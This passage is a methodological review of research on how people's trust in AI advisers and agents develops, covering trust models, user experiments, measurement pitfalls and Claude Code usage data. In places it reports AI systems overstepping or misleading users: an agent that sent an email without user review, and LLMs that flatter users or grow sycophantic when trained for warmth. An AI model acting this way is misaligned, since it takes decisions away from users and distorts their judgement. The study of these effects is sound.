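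All these figures measure reliance. Participants rated the adviser only once, after the fifth conversation, so the experiments didn't track how their stated trust developed. In Experiment 1, they rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. The average was 4.1 for the always-right adviser, 3.9 for the half-right one and 2.5 for the always-wrong one. Five conversations with feedback were enough to produce a 1.6-point gap between the best and worst advisers.

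Yet 61% of the people with the always-wrong adviser had just followed it on the final question. This conflicts with their ratings less than it seems to, because they had been only 21% confident in their own answer, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. People may also follow an adviser on a puzzle with no money at stake but refuse its advice about a real problem.

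A questionnaire can reveal doubts about an adviser that have no visible effect on behaviour. Without feedback, people in Experiment 2 thought that the always-right adviser had made errors less often (3.0 out of 7) than the other two (4.0 each), but they followed all three equally.

People were worse at judging why an adviser was wrong than at noticing that it was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong adviser's errors. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they couldn't tell whether the adviser lacked ability or integrity.

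### A model that counts successes and failures

A simple model can reproduce much of this pattern. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust at any moment by a beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Two numbers set its shape: α, which grows with good experiences, and β, which grows with bad ones. The model's prediction is the average of the distribution:

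trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount *s* to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount *f* to β. Both amounts and the starting values of α and β vary from person to person. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) interprets the starting values as a person's earlier good and bad experiences with automation in general. They therefore represent initial learned trust, which exists before the session begins.

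Suppose someone starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so her trust is 8 / 10, or 0.80. Let *s* be 2 and *f* be 5, so that a failure weighs two and a half times as much as a success. Her trust rises to 10 / 12, or 0.83, if the system's first answer is right, and falls to 8 / 15, or 0.53, if it is wrong. Five trials then go as follows.

| System | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
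| Always right | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Always wrong | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The first failure lowers trust by 0.27, eight times as much as the first success raises it. The heavier weight of failures explains only part of this difference. Trust that starts high has further to fall than to rise, so even if successes and failures both had a weight of 2, the first failure would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.67, four times the gain from a success. A quick fall from a high starting point is therefore not enough to show that people weigh failures more heavily.

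There is separate evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to individual people, the effect of a failure (*f*) was generally larger than the effect of a success (*s*). *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also cites experiments going back to 1992 that found the same pattern.

The invented numbers resemble the results of Jones and colleagues if trust means the chance of following the advice. After four trials, the model gives 0.89 for the always-right system and 0.50 for the half-right one, while the shares in Experiment 4 were 90% and 55%. The closeness of these values means little, because different starting values would have changed the model's results. It is more informative that both show a small gain and a large loss.

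Experiment 3 suggests a smaller imbalance between the effects of failures and successes. The two groups without feedback averaged 43%. If that is the starting point, four successes have to raise it to 67% and four failures have to lower it to 21%, which requires failures to weigh only about 1.4 times as much as successes.

The model leaves out the user's confidence in her own answer. In Experiment 3, each extra ten points of initial confidence cut the odds of following the adviser by about a quarter. In Experiment 1, reliance on the always-wrong adviser went back up from 35% in the fourth conversation to 61% in the fifth, even though the adviser's record had got worse, probably because people felt sure about the fourth question but not the fifth.

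The model also assumes that people see immediately whether the system succeeded. If they can't tell, the model adds nothing to α or β and trust doesn't change, much as reliance didn't in Experiment 2.

Another consequence of the model is that each new experience matters less than the one before. For the person in the example, a failure at the start costs 0.27, while a failure after 50 successes would lower her trust only from 0.98 to 0.94. (A long run of harmless prompts could similarly have contributed to the fall in rejected commands during the sessions of Anthropic's testers.) If the system succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

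*r·s* / [*r·s* + (1 − *r*)·*f*]

Trust in a system that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.90 with equal weights, but at 0.78 with weights of 2 and 5, so this user would continue to trust the system less than its accuracy warrants.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for about an hour. The drones' alerts about possible threats were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Access to each person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that, helped the model make its predictions.

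Guo and Yang call the people whose trust followed the model "Bayesian decision makers". The model didn't fit "oscillators", whose ratings swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. An average over all three types would describe each of them poorly.

The model can also be tested on how trust recovers after an error. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), which measured drivers' trust at one intersection after another, describes how trust builds up, drops sharply once people see that the automation isn't perfect, and then recovers by less than it first rose. The model can reproduce this pattern for a user who starts undecided (α = β = 2). Five successes raise her trust from 0.50 to 0.86, one failure lowers it to 0.63, and five more successes raise it only to 0.76.

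### Five tasks with an agent that acts

An adviser can give a wrong answer, but an agent can also do something its user didn't want. Pochampally and colleagues studied this with 20 computer science students who had never used OpenClaw. Each student spent about 45 minutes using the agent, which worked with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated it from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

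| Order | Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| 2 | Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| 3 | Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| 4 | Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| 5 | Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

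The students trusted the agent least with the email, which was also by far the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting. The agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky.

Pochampally and colleagues see this as delegation regret, in which a user objects to the unauthorised action, not to the quality of the work. They distinguish it from confusion about what a machine is doing, because the user understands what the agent did.

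The email task is a slightly awkward example because students were instructed to have the agent write and send the email. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. These students had authorised the task but objected to losing the final decision to send. The tenant's case is clearer because she had never agreed to an email.

Poorer work could also explain some of the lower trust, because students rated the email task as the least successful of the five. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because students did not report a significantly stronger need to check the result for the email (3.80) than for the other tasks (3.15 to 3.65). They mainly wanted the agent to ask first. Asking first might remove the regret without increasing trust, since experiments that gave users more control seldom found an effect on trust.

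Not every unexpected action lowered trust. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, yet average trust was 3.85. Pochampally and colleagues think the email was different because it couldn't be undone and another person would see it. We can't tell from the five tasks which reason mattered more. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only recommended a file and left the submission to the student.

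The students' trust ratings changed little over the session, from 3.90 after the first task to 3.80 after the last. Trust rose to 3.95 in the third task, when it should have stayed low if the email had taught them to distrust the agent. Their wish for approval also fell back to slightly below its starting level. The drop in trust after the email therefore looks like a change in situational trust, which depends on the task at hand, rather than in learned trust.

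However, every student did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't fully separate the two. Students might have rated any second task lower, for instance because the novelty had worn off. They might also have trusted the agent more in the third task if it hadn't just sent an email without asking. The study could have tested this by having half the students do the email task last. If the email had a lasting effect, students who had already done that task would trust the agent less when comparing internships than those who hadn't. A rating before the first task would also have helped, because 15 of the 20 students had named security and unintended actions as a worry before they used OpenClaw.

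### Trust and self-confidence, turn by turn

Studying one continuous task avoids having to compare different tasks. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people who already used LLMs to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in up to 30 minutes, with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the LLM, and once at the end, participants rated their trust in the LLM to support them in the task and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could complete the task on their own, each from 1 to 7.

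Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. Participants took 4.67 turns on average, so over a typical session trust rose by about half a point and self-efficacy fell by about the same amount.

Most individuals changed less than these averages might suggest. Park and colleagues counted a change only if it reached two points, because smaller differences in one person's ratings could be noise. Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants, rose for 15.6% and fell for 1.0%. The rest moved by two points and came back. Self-efficacy was less steady. It was stable for 56.6%, fell for 27.5%, and dropped and recovered for 10.9%.

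People whose trust rose started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for those whose trust was stable. Sceptics may learn the most from using an LLM. But the scale also leaves no room for a two-point rise from 6 or 7, so people who started there couldn't have been in the first group.

Two details of the method make the size of the change uncertain. The rating before the task was about LLMs and academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this LLM and this essay, so some of the apparent change could come from the different question. People also saw their previous rating each time, which probably encouraged them to repeat it and made trust look steadier than it was.

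Trust rose although nobody told the participants how good their essays were. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, by contrast, reliance mostly stayed flat without feedback. Park and colleagues suggest that people treat each fluent, coherent response as a success, because judging the quality of a revision takes much more effort. Both results are consistent with the beta model if trust depends on whether the user *thinks* the system succeeded. A user can't easily tell whether an answer to a physics puzzle is right, but a polished paragraph looks like good work even if the argument is weak.

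The fall in self-efficacy may matter more for users than the small rise in trust. People whose self-efficacy fell asked the LLM to edit their text more often than those whose self-efficacy was stable, and their essays contained more of its wording. They also felt less like the essay's author and less in control of the writing process. Those whose self-efficacy fell and then recovered asked for feedback on their own drafts more often than those whose self-efficacy only fell.

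It is unclear whether handing over the editing makes people doubt their own ability or people who already doubt it hand over more. Self-efficacy fell more slowly among people who trusted the LLM more, so rising trust doesn't seem to cause the decline.

### Does manner matter apart from accuracy?

An assistant's manner could affect trust even if its answers stayed the same. *Personalized to Persuade* tested two aspects of manner with 407 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read that a fictional city was planning a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They said whether they would approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

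The assistant gave every participant the same counterarguments, but its tone and use of contextualisation varied. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis, while the neutral version did neither. The contextualised version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Each participant saw one of the four combinations.

| Assistant | Emotional trust (1–7) | Competent trust (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (0–100) | Approvers who switched to rejection |
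|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not contextualised | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, contextualised | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 | 56% |

Emotional trust is how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. Neither warmth nor contextualisation significantly changed emotional trust or competent trust. People did notice the difference in tone, rating the warm versions 5.41 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 4.49 for the other versions.

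The standard errors also rule out large effects. For warmth, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.34 points for emotional trust and from −0.33 to 0.19 for competent trust. For contextualisation, the intervals extend slightly lower, to a drop of just under half a point, so it could still reduce trust slightly.

"Competent trust" is a misleading name, because its three items measure whether people think the assistant is unbiased and honest and has integrity, not whether they think it is good at analysing budgets. The experiment therefore shows that a warm tone did little to increase people's comfort with the assistant or their belief in its honesty. It does not show whether the tone affected their view of the assistant's skill.

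Reliance didn't differ significantly either. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, with little variation between the four versions. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that decided twice without an assistant. The decision was also hypothetical and had no correct answer, so the switches can't show whether people relied on the assistant appropriately.

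The assistant's manner did affect how persuasive it was, measured by how far people's confidence in the experts fell. Confidence fell most with the plain, neutral assistant. Warmth or contextualisation alone made the assistant less persuasive, but combining them roughly cancelled this effect. Praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, although the study didn't ask participants about this. So confidence in the experts can change by several points while trust in the assistant and the final decision stay much the same.

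In the conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded, however, the odds that a participant would adopt the LLM's answer were about 2.5 times as high when its first message complimented their intelligence or reasoning. The researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation, including whether they disagreed, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so the LLM may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view.

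Flattery isn't necessary for high reliance. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of its conversations in Experiment 4, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions in the earlier experiments. Yet 90% of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer if it had a good record. Unlike these experiments, *Personalized to Persuade* assigned praise at random, and found that it didn't increase trust. However, "Great question" is a milder compliment than telling someone that her reasoning is excellent, and it came together with emojis. A much better test would vary only compliments about the user's reasoning and ask about trust after each conversation.

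Giving reasons has a larger and better-established effect than a friendly tone. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned participants to either a conversation or a one-line hint naming the answer, and the answers were equally accurate in both. On the final question, 42% of those who had a conversation switched, compared with 17% of those who received only a hint. Participants found the conversational adviser more persuasive and likeable than the hints, but more likely to be mistaken.

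How confident a system sounds can also affect trust. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) with an LLM-based search engine. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with its answers less and were less willing to trust it. Lower trust is an improvement only if the system sounds unsure when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer equally, people also lose trust in its correct answers.

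These experiments hold accuracy constant to isolate the effect of the assistant's manner, but in a real product the two can change together. *Personalized to Persuade* also cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training LLMs to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to agree with the user. If this happens, users who can check the assistant's work would have good reason to trust it less, while those who can't might notice only the change in tone.

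## When is a before-and-after difference a real change?

A rise in trust scores over a session shows a change in trust only if people rated the same thing both times and wouldn't have changed their answers anyway. Unchanged scores are just as hard to interpret, because a small study can miss a real shift. *From Fixed to Flexible*, the study of a chatbot with an adjustable personality, illustrates nearly all of these problems.

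### A rise of 0.28 points

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 60 people through the survey platform Prolific. Each had three short conversations with the chatbot, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team. They could use sliders to adjust eight of its traits, such as decency and neuroticism. The study took about an hour. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, their trust in AI in general at the start and their trust in the chatbot at the end. The average rating was 3.57 at the start and 3.85 at the end, a difference of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40, *t* = 4.49).

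The *t* statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual differences divided by √*n*. The paired effect size leaves out √*n*, so it follows from the published figures:

paired effect size = average difference / standard deviation of the differences = *t* / √*n* = 4.49 / √60 = 0.58

The standard deviation of the differences must therefore be 0.28 / 0.58, or about 0.48. Dividing 0.28 by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves (about 0.57) would give a smaller effect size of 0.49. The differences vary less than the ratings because people who gave a high rating at the start tended to give a high one at the end (the implied correlation is about 0.64). A paired effect size is therefore not comparable with the *d* from an experiment on two separate groups.

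A difference this clear is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Someone can give restaurants in general a 3 and tonight's restaurant a 4 without changing her mind about either. Because the study measured only views of AI in general before and only views of the chatbot after, it would have found the same two numbers in every invented example below.

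| What happened | AI in general: before → after | This chatbot: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The conversations built trust in the chatbot | 3.57 → 3.57 | 3.57 → 3.85 |
| People expected a good chatbot and got one | 3.57 → 3.57 | 3.85 → 3.85 |
| The chatbot was a disappointment | 3.57 → 3.57 | 4.10 → 3.85 |
| The conversations built trust in AI in general | 3.57 → 3.85 | 3.57 → 3.85 |

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that using the chatbot increased trust, and they attribute the increase to its competence and humanlike warmth. Data they already have may provide better evidence of an increase. After each conversation, participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot had been, and the order of the topics was random. Comparing the ratings from everyone's first and last conversations would compare answers to the same question about the same chatbot. The paper reports these ratings by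 topic but not by order.

### Other reasons for a higher score

The study had no control group, so even if participants had rated the chatbot both times, a change in their ratings could have had other causes. People's answers can change within an hour because they relax, get tired or have seen the questions before. A control group that answered the same questions an hour apart, without using the chatbot, would show how much answers change for these reasons. Testing whether the sliders mattered would require a different control group that used the same chatbot without sliders. All 60 participants had sliders, and 15 said moving the sliders had little effect.

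Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), studies involving computers often don't control for this. The evidence on how much it matters is mixed. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 Prolific participants what the study was expected to find. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Those who read that the researchers expected generosity were more likely than the control group to name it as the hypothesis (57% compared with 14%), but they didn't give significantly more (an average of 35 cents compared with 32). Woodley and colleagues estimate that demand effects in such experiments are typically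 smaller than *d* = 0.20.

In the chatbot study, a demand effect of *d* = 0.20 would be about 0.11 points, less than half of the rise. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average of 0.21, but the effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. The top of that range would be half a point on the trust scale. Demand effects therefore probably don't explain the whole rise, but they could.

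Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. A very low trust rating is often partly bad luck, such as a bad mood or a misread question, and the bad luck seldom repeats itself. It can't explain the average rise of 0.28, because the study included everyone regardless of their starting score, so movements up and down should cancel out. It would matter a lot if the researchers had recruited only people who distrusted AI, or had reported results for that group separately. Given a correlation of 0.64, the best prediction of someone's later score is

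later score = 3.85 + 0.60 × (first score − 3.57)

Someone who started at 2.57 would be expected to gain 0.68 points, and someone who started at 4.57 to lose 0.12. Noise in the ratings could produce this pattern even if the chatbot affected everyone equally, so the pattern doesn't establish that the chatbot wins over sceptics and disappoints enthusiasts. Noise could also explain why Park and colleagues found that people whose trust in an LLM rose during an essay task had started with unusually low trust.

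*The need to control for regression to the mean* (Yu and Chen, 2015) shows that people can seem to conform to a group's ratings they never saw. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces, then rated them again half an hour later. In earlier experiments of this kind, people saw other people's average rating between their two ratings and seemed to move towards it. Yu and Chen told their participants that a group rating was on the screen but that they wouldn't be able to see it. In the usual analysis, they still appeared to conform to it. The computer had set each group rating relative to the participant's own, so faces with high ratings tended to get a lower group rating, and those high ratings then fell because of regression to the mean. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen controlled for the initial ratings.

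*Single group, pre- and post-test research designs* reports the same pattern among language learners.

The 2012 article also reviews 490 papers, 13% of which evaluated an intervention. A quarter of these evaluations measured a single group before and after, and none of those mentioned regression to the mean as a possible explanation.

A rating made before using a system may also measure something different from one made afterwards. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, found that people's answers formed two dimensions when they rated products they hadn't used and three when they rated products they had. But the products also differed (self-driving cars and phone navigation, for example), so experience may not be the reason. In the chatbot study, 59 of the 60 participants had used chatbots before, so their first ratings were based on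 experience with other systems.

Using a system can also change what the points on a scale mean to a person, which Howard and colleagues named "response shift" in 1979. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, they had studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants had started judging themselves more strictly. A tenant's answer to "I can rely on the system" could shift in a similar way after her AI agent emails the landlord without being asked. Before the email, she may take "rely" to mean that the agent gets facts right. Afterwards, she may take it to mean that the agent also asks before acting. Her rating would fall partly because the statement now covers more.

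Howard and colleagues' remedy was the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again at the end, using their new standards. But people may misremember how they felt, or assume they have changed. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* makes this objection. A then-test is useful as an extra question, but it can't replace a rating made at the start.

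Finally, the wording of the items changed. The paper cites Jian and colleagues for its questionnaire, but the items it prints for the start of the study are versions of 17 of the 19 items in Körber's TiA, as listed in the HRI Scale Database. "The system state was always clear to me" became "The internal state of AI systems is usually clear to me", which is easier to agree with. This would raise the starting score and so hide an increase in trust. Other items could exaggerate an increase. Two of the 17 are about familiarity, which rises with use, and one more point on each would raise the average by 0.12.

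### What a null result shows

A non-significant result could mean that trust stayed the same or that the study was too small to detect a change. *SRLAgent* (2025), a study of a learning game with an LLM assistant, measured trust in AI before and after use in a group of 16 people. The average rose from 4.66 to 4.91, which was not significant (*t* = 1.62, *p* = 0.127). The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from −0.08 to 0.58, so the true change could plausibly be a slight fall or a rise twice as large as the one observed. If the true change equaled the observed one, a study with 16 people would detect it only about a third of the time.

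The number of people needed to detect a shift with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the differences / shift]²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power, and they add up to 2.80. The chatbot study's standard deviation was 0.483 before rounding, so detecting a shift of 0.1 points requires (2.80 × 0.483 / 0.1)², or about 183 people. Correcting for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 185.

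With a control group, researchers compare two average changes, each with its own error. This doubles the variance, so each group needs twice as many people as a study without a control group, and the whole study needs four times as many.

| Shift to detect | One group, measured twice | With a control group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 23 people | 42 per group |
| 0.2 points | 48 people | 93 per group |
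| 0.1 points | 185 people | 370 per group |
| 0.05 points | 735 people | 1,470 per group |

A study of 60 people measured twice can reliably detect a shift of about 0.18 points. Having people rate the same system with the same items both times should make smaller shifts detectable, because the two ratings would probably correlate more strongly. If the correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.64, about 105 people would be enough to detect a shift of 0.1 points in a single group.

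### Showing that a change is too small to matter

No study can show that a change is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is smaller than anything worth caring about. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure called two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest change that matters, such as 0.2 points.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of 0.2 or more.
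3. Test whether they rule out a rise of 0.2 or more.
4. If both tests succeed, conclude that any change is too small to matter.

As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses a 5% error rate.

*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) used this threshold on five-point scales. AI-assisted news differed from human-written news by −0.014 points on credibility and by 0.010 points on intention to read in future. Both differences are close to zero, but only the credibility difference passed the test. Its standard error was 0.060, giving an interval from about −0.11 to 0.08. The standard error for future reading was 0.124, so the interval runs from about −0.19 to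 0.21 and just crosses the threshold.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate their back pain on a line 100 millimetres long. Patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so researchers treat that as the smallest change that matters. Researchers could do the same for trust by asking users at the end of a study how their trust in the agent has changed, then finding the average change in trust score among those who say "slightly more". They could also measure how much trust has to change before users alter their agent's permissions, which would matter more for safety.

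Ruling out a small change takes about as many people as detecting one. If trust truly didn't change, a study like the chatbot one would need about 200 people measured twice to have an 80% chance of ruling out a shift of 0.1 points. With a control group, it would need about 400 people per group.

### Four explanations for no change

Even a large study that finds no change after one session leaves four explanations open. The agent may have no effect on trust, or people may have had too little exposure to it. The questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect a change. Or it may measure a trait, such as a general tendency to trust machines, instead of a state, such as trust in this agent today.

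Researchers could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning people to one session with an ordinary agent, ten sessions with the same agent, or one session with an agent that makes obvious mistakes and reveals them. Everyone would answer the questionnaire under test, plus a few items that name the agent. The explanations predict different results on the questionnaire under test.

| Explanation | One session | Ten sessions | Faulty agent |
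|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No change | No change | Falls |
| Too little exposure | No change | Changes | Falls |
| Insensitive measure | No change | No change | No change, though people stop using the agent |
| Trait instead of state | No change | Little or no change | Little or no change, but the items naming the agent fall |

The faulty agent is a positive control, a condition in which a working measure must show a difference. The always-right and always-wrong advisers that Jones and colleagues used would be suitable, as long as people get feedback. A measure that detects such an obvious difference could still miss a subtle one, so an agent that makes only occasional mistakes would be worth adding.

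The average change can also be zero when users change in opposite directions. If half the users gained half a point and the other half lost half a point, the average would stay the same, but individual changes would vary more than in a control group. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of the changes as well as their average.

### A better short study

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) has several features worth copying. Participants reported their general tendency to trust automation once, at the start. They then answered the TiA's two items on trust itself after every trial, and the researchers also studied what they delegated. A study of an email agent could build on this as follows:

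1. Measure general traits once, then let everyone do two short tasks with the agent, so that the first rating rests on some experience of it.
2. Ask about trust in this agent with the three S-TIAS items and a few distrust items. Ask about perceived control with separate items on directing, correcting and stopping it. Test these beforehand on people with a working stop button and people with a dead one.
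3. Record behaviour by having people choose which actions the agent may take without asking, in a task where its mistakes reduce their bonus.
4. Randomly assign half the people to use the agent for 40 minutes and the other half to do the same tasks by hand.
5. Repeat the questions and the choice of permissions in both groups, with identical wording and without showing earlier answers. Then ask what people thought the study was trying to show.
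6. Contact both groups again four weeks later and repeat the same measures.

A trust game is an alternative behavioural measure. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people played one with an AI, risking up to 100 points worth real money. But participants read that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, whereas an assistant is supposed to serve its user. Choosing an agent's permissions is closer to the decision its users face.

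To detect a difference of 0.1 points between the groups' changes, the study would need about 370 people per group. Comparing the final scores while adjusting for the initial scores, as Yu and Chen recommend, would reduce this to about 300. If a quarter of the participants didn't return after four weeks, the researchers would have to start with 400 per group. They should also check whether the people who dropped out had trusted the agent less, because losing those people would make trust appear to grow.

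## What changes over weeks and months of use?

Over months of use, people let a coding agent do more without approval, and they also interrupt it more often. It is less clear whether they trust it more. When researchers have collected trust ratings weeks or months apart, the averages have usually risen or fallen by less than a point, and a single session can produce changes just as large. Hardly any evidence exists on perceived control over such periods.

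### Claude Code users over hundreds of sessions

The most direct evidence on long use of an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval, meaning without any approval prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, typically about 45 seconds.)

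Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. The company also thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust".

The change in supervision can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate in auto-approved sessions and at another in sessions with prompts. If auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions and interruptions go from 5% to 9% of turns, those rates have to be 21% and 1%:

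0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

This assumes both kinds of session have the same number of turns, but a twentyfold difference is hard to believe in any case. People probably also came to interrupt more within each kind of session. Anthropic suggests this may be because experienced users give Claude harder tasks that need more human input.

Users also seem to interrupt more to steer Claude than to stop dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Although the interruption rate nearly doubled, experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

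### Who reaches 750 sessions?

Someone who signed up on 19 September would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by 18 February, when Anthropic published the analysis. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Survivorship bias can change an average when people drop out, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. A hundred are enthusiasts who auto-approve 42% of their sessions from the first day and go on to reach 750 sessions. The other 900 auto-approve 18% and stop before then. The average is 20.4% at the tenth session, when everyone is still included, and 42% at the 750th, when only the enthusiasts remain. If the less keen users leave gradually, the average also rises gradually, so a gradual curve doesn't rule out survivorship bias. Anthropic could check by drawing the curve only for people who reached 750 sessions,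 starting from their first.

Even if individuals did change, they may have done so for convenience. Anthropic acknowledges that manual approval was the default at the time, so people who preferred auto-approval from the start first had to change the setting. Others may have tired of the prompts.

The models also improved during these months. A 750th session has to fall late in the period, whereas people had their tenth sessions throughout it, so the experienced users were on average using newer models. Anthropic argues that better models don't explain the whole change, because the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without jumps when new models came out. But that evidence covers only extreme turns and doesn't measure approval. Users may also need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump.

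Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline was measured at one company over calendar time, whereas the rise in interruptions per turn comes from comparing users by experience, so the two findings are compatible. The direction of a trend in oversight can depend on which users are counted and how.

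The biggest gap is that nobody asked these users how much they trusted Claude or how much control they felt they had. Chiatti and colleagues propose a design that would help. Researchers would record what people delegate during ordinary work and ask for trust ratings only occasionally, to avoid disturbing that work. The February figures for Claude Code can no longer be extended because the default changed in August.

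### The same students after an hour and after ten days

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in the same people after both short and longer exposure. The study surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students answered near the start of an 80-minute lecture, at the end of it, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

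| Statement (rated 1–5) | Before | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| The student understands Copilot well enough to predict what it will do (paraphrased) | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's (paraphrased) | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |

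Students' overall trust in Copilot did not rise significantly after either the lecture or the project, so Shah and colleagues' conclusion that trust rose on average throughout is too strong. The clear gains were in how predictable students found Copilot after the lecture and how highly they rated its output after the project.

The average changes in trust were small, but many individual students reported a change. When the researchers asked them directly after the lecture, 35 said their trust had risen and 12 said it had fallen. After the project, 28 said it had risen and 26 said it had fallen, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 35 students who had gained trust in the lecture, 14 said they lost some during the project. Incorrect code was among the most common reasons. One student repeatedly asked Copilot for the file that needed changing and gave it the entire code base, but still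 had to find the file without its help.

However, students used Copilot for only 13 minutes of the lecture. They spent most of the rest watching demonstrations, including some of Copilot's mistakes, and learning how language models work. This teaching, rather than the brief use, probably explains much of the gain in predictability. The project was also a much harder task, so students may have lost trust because of the difficulty and not because ten days had passed.

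### Liking a tool more without trusting it more

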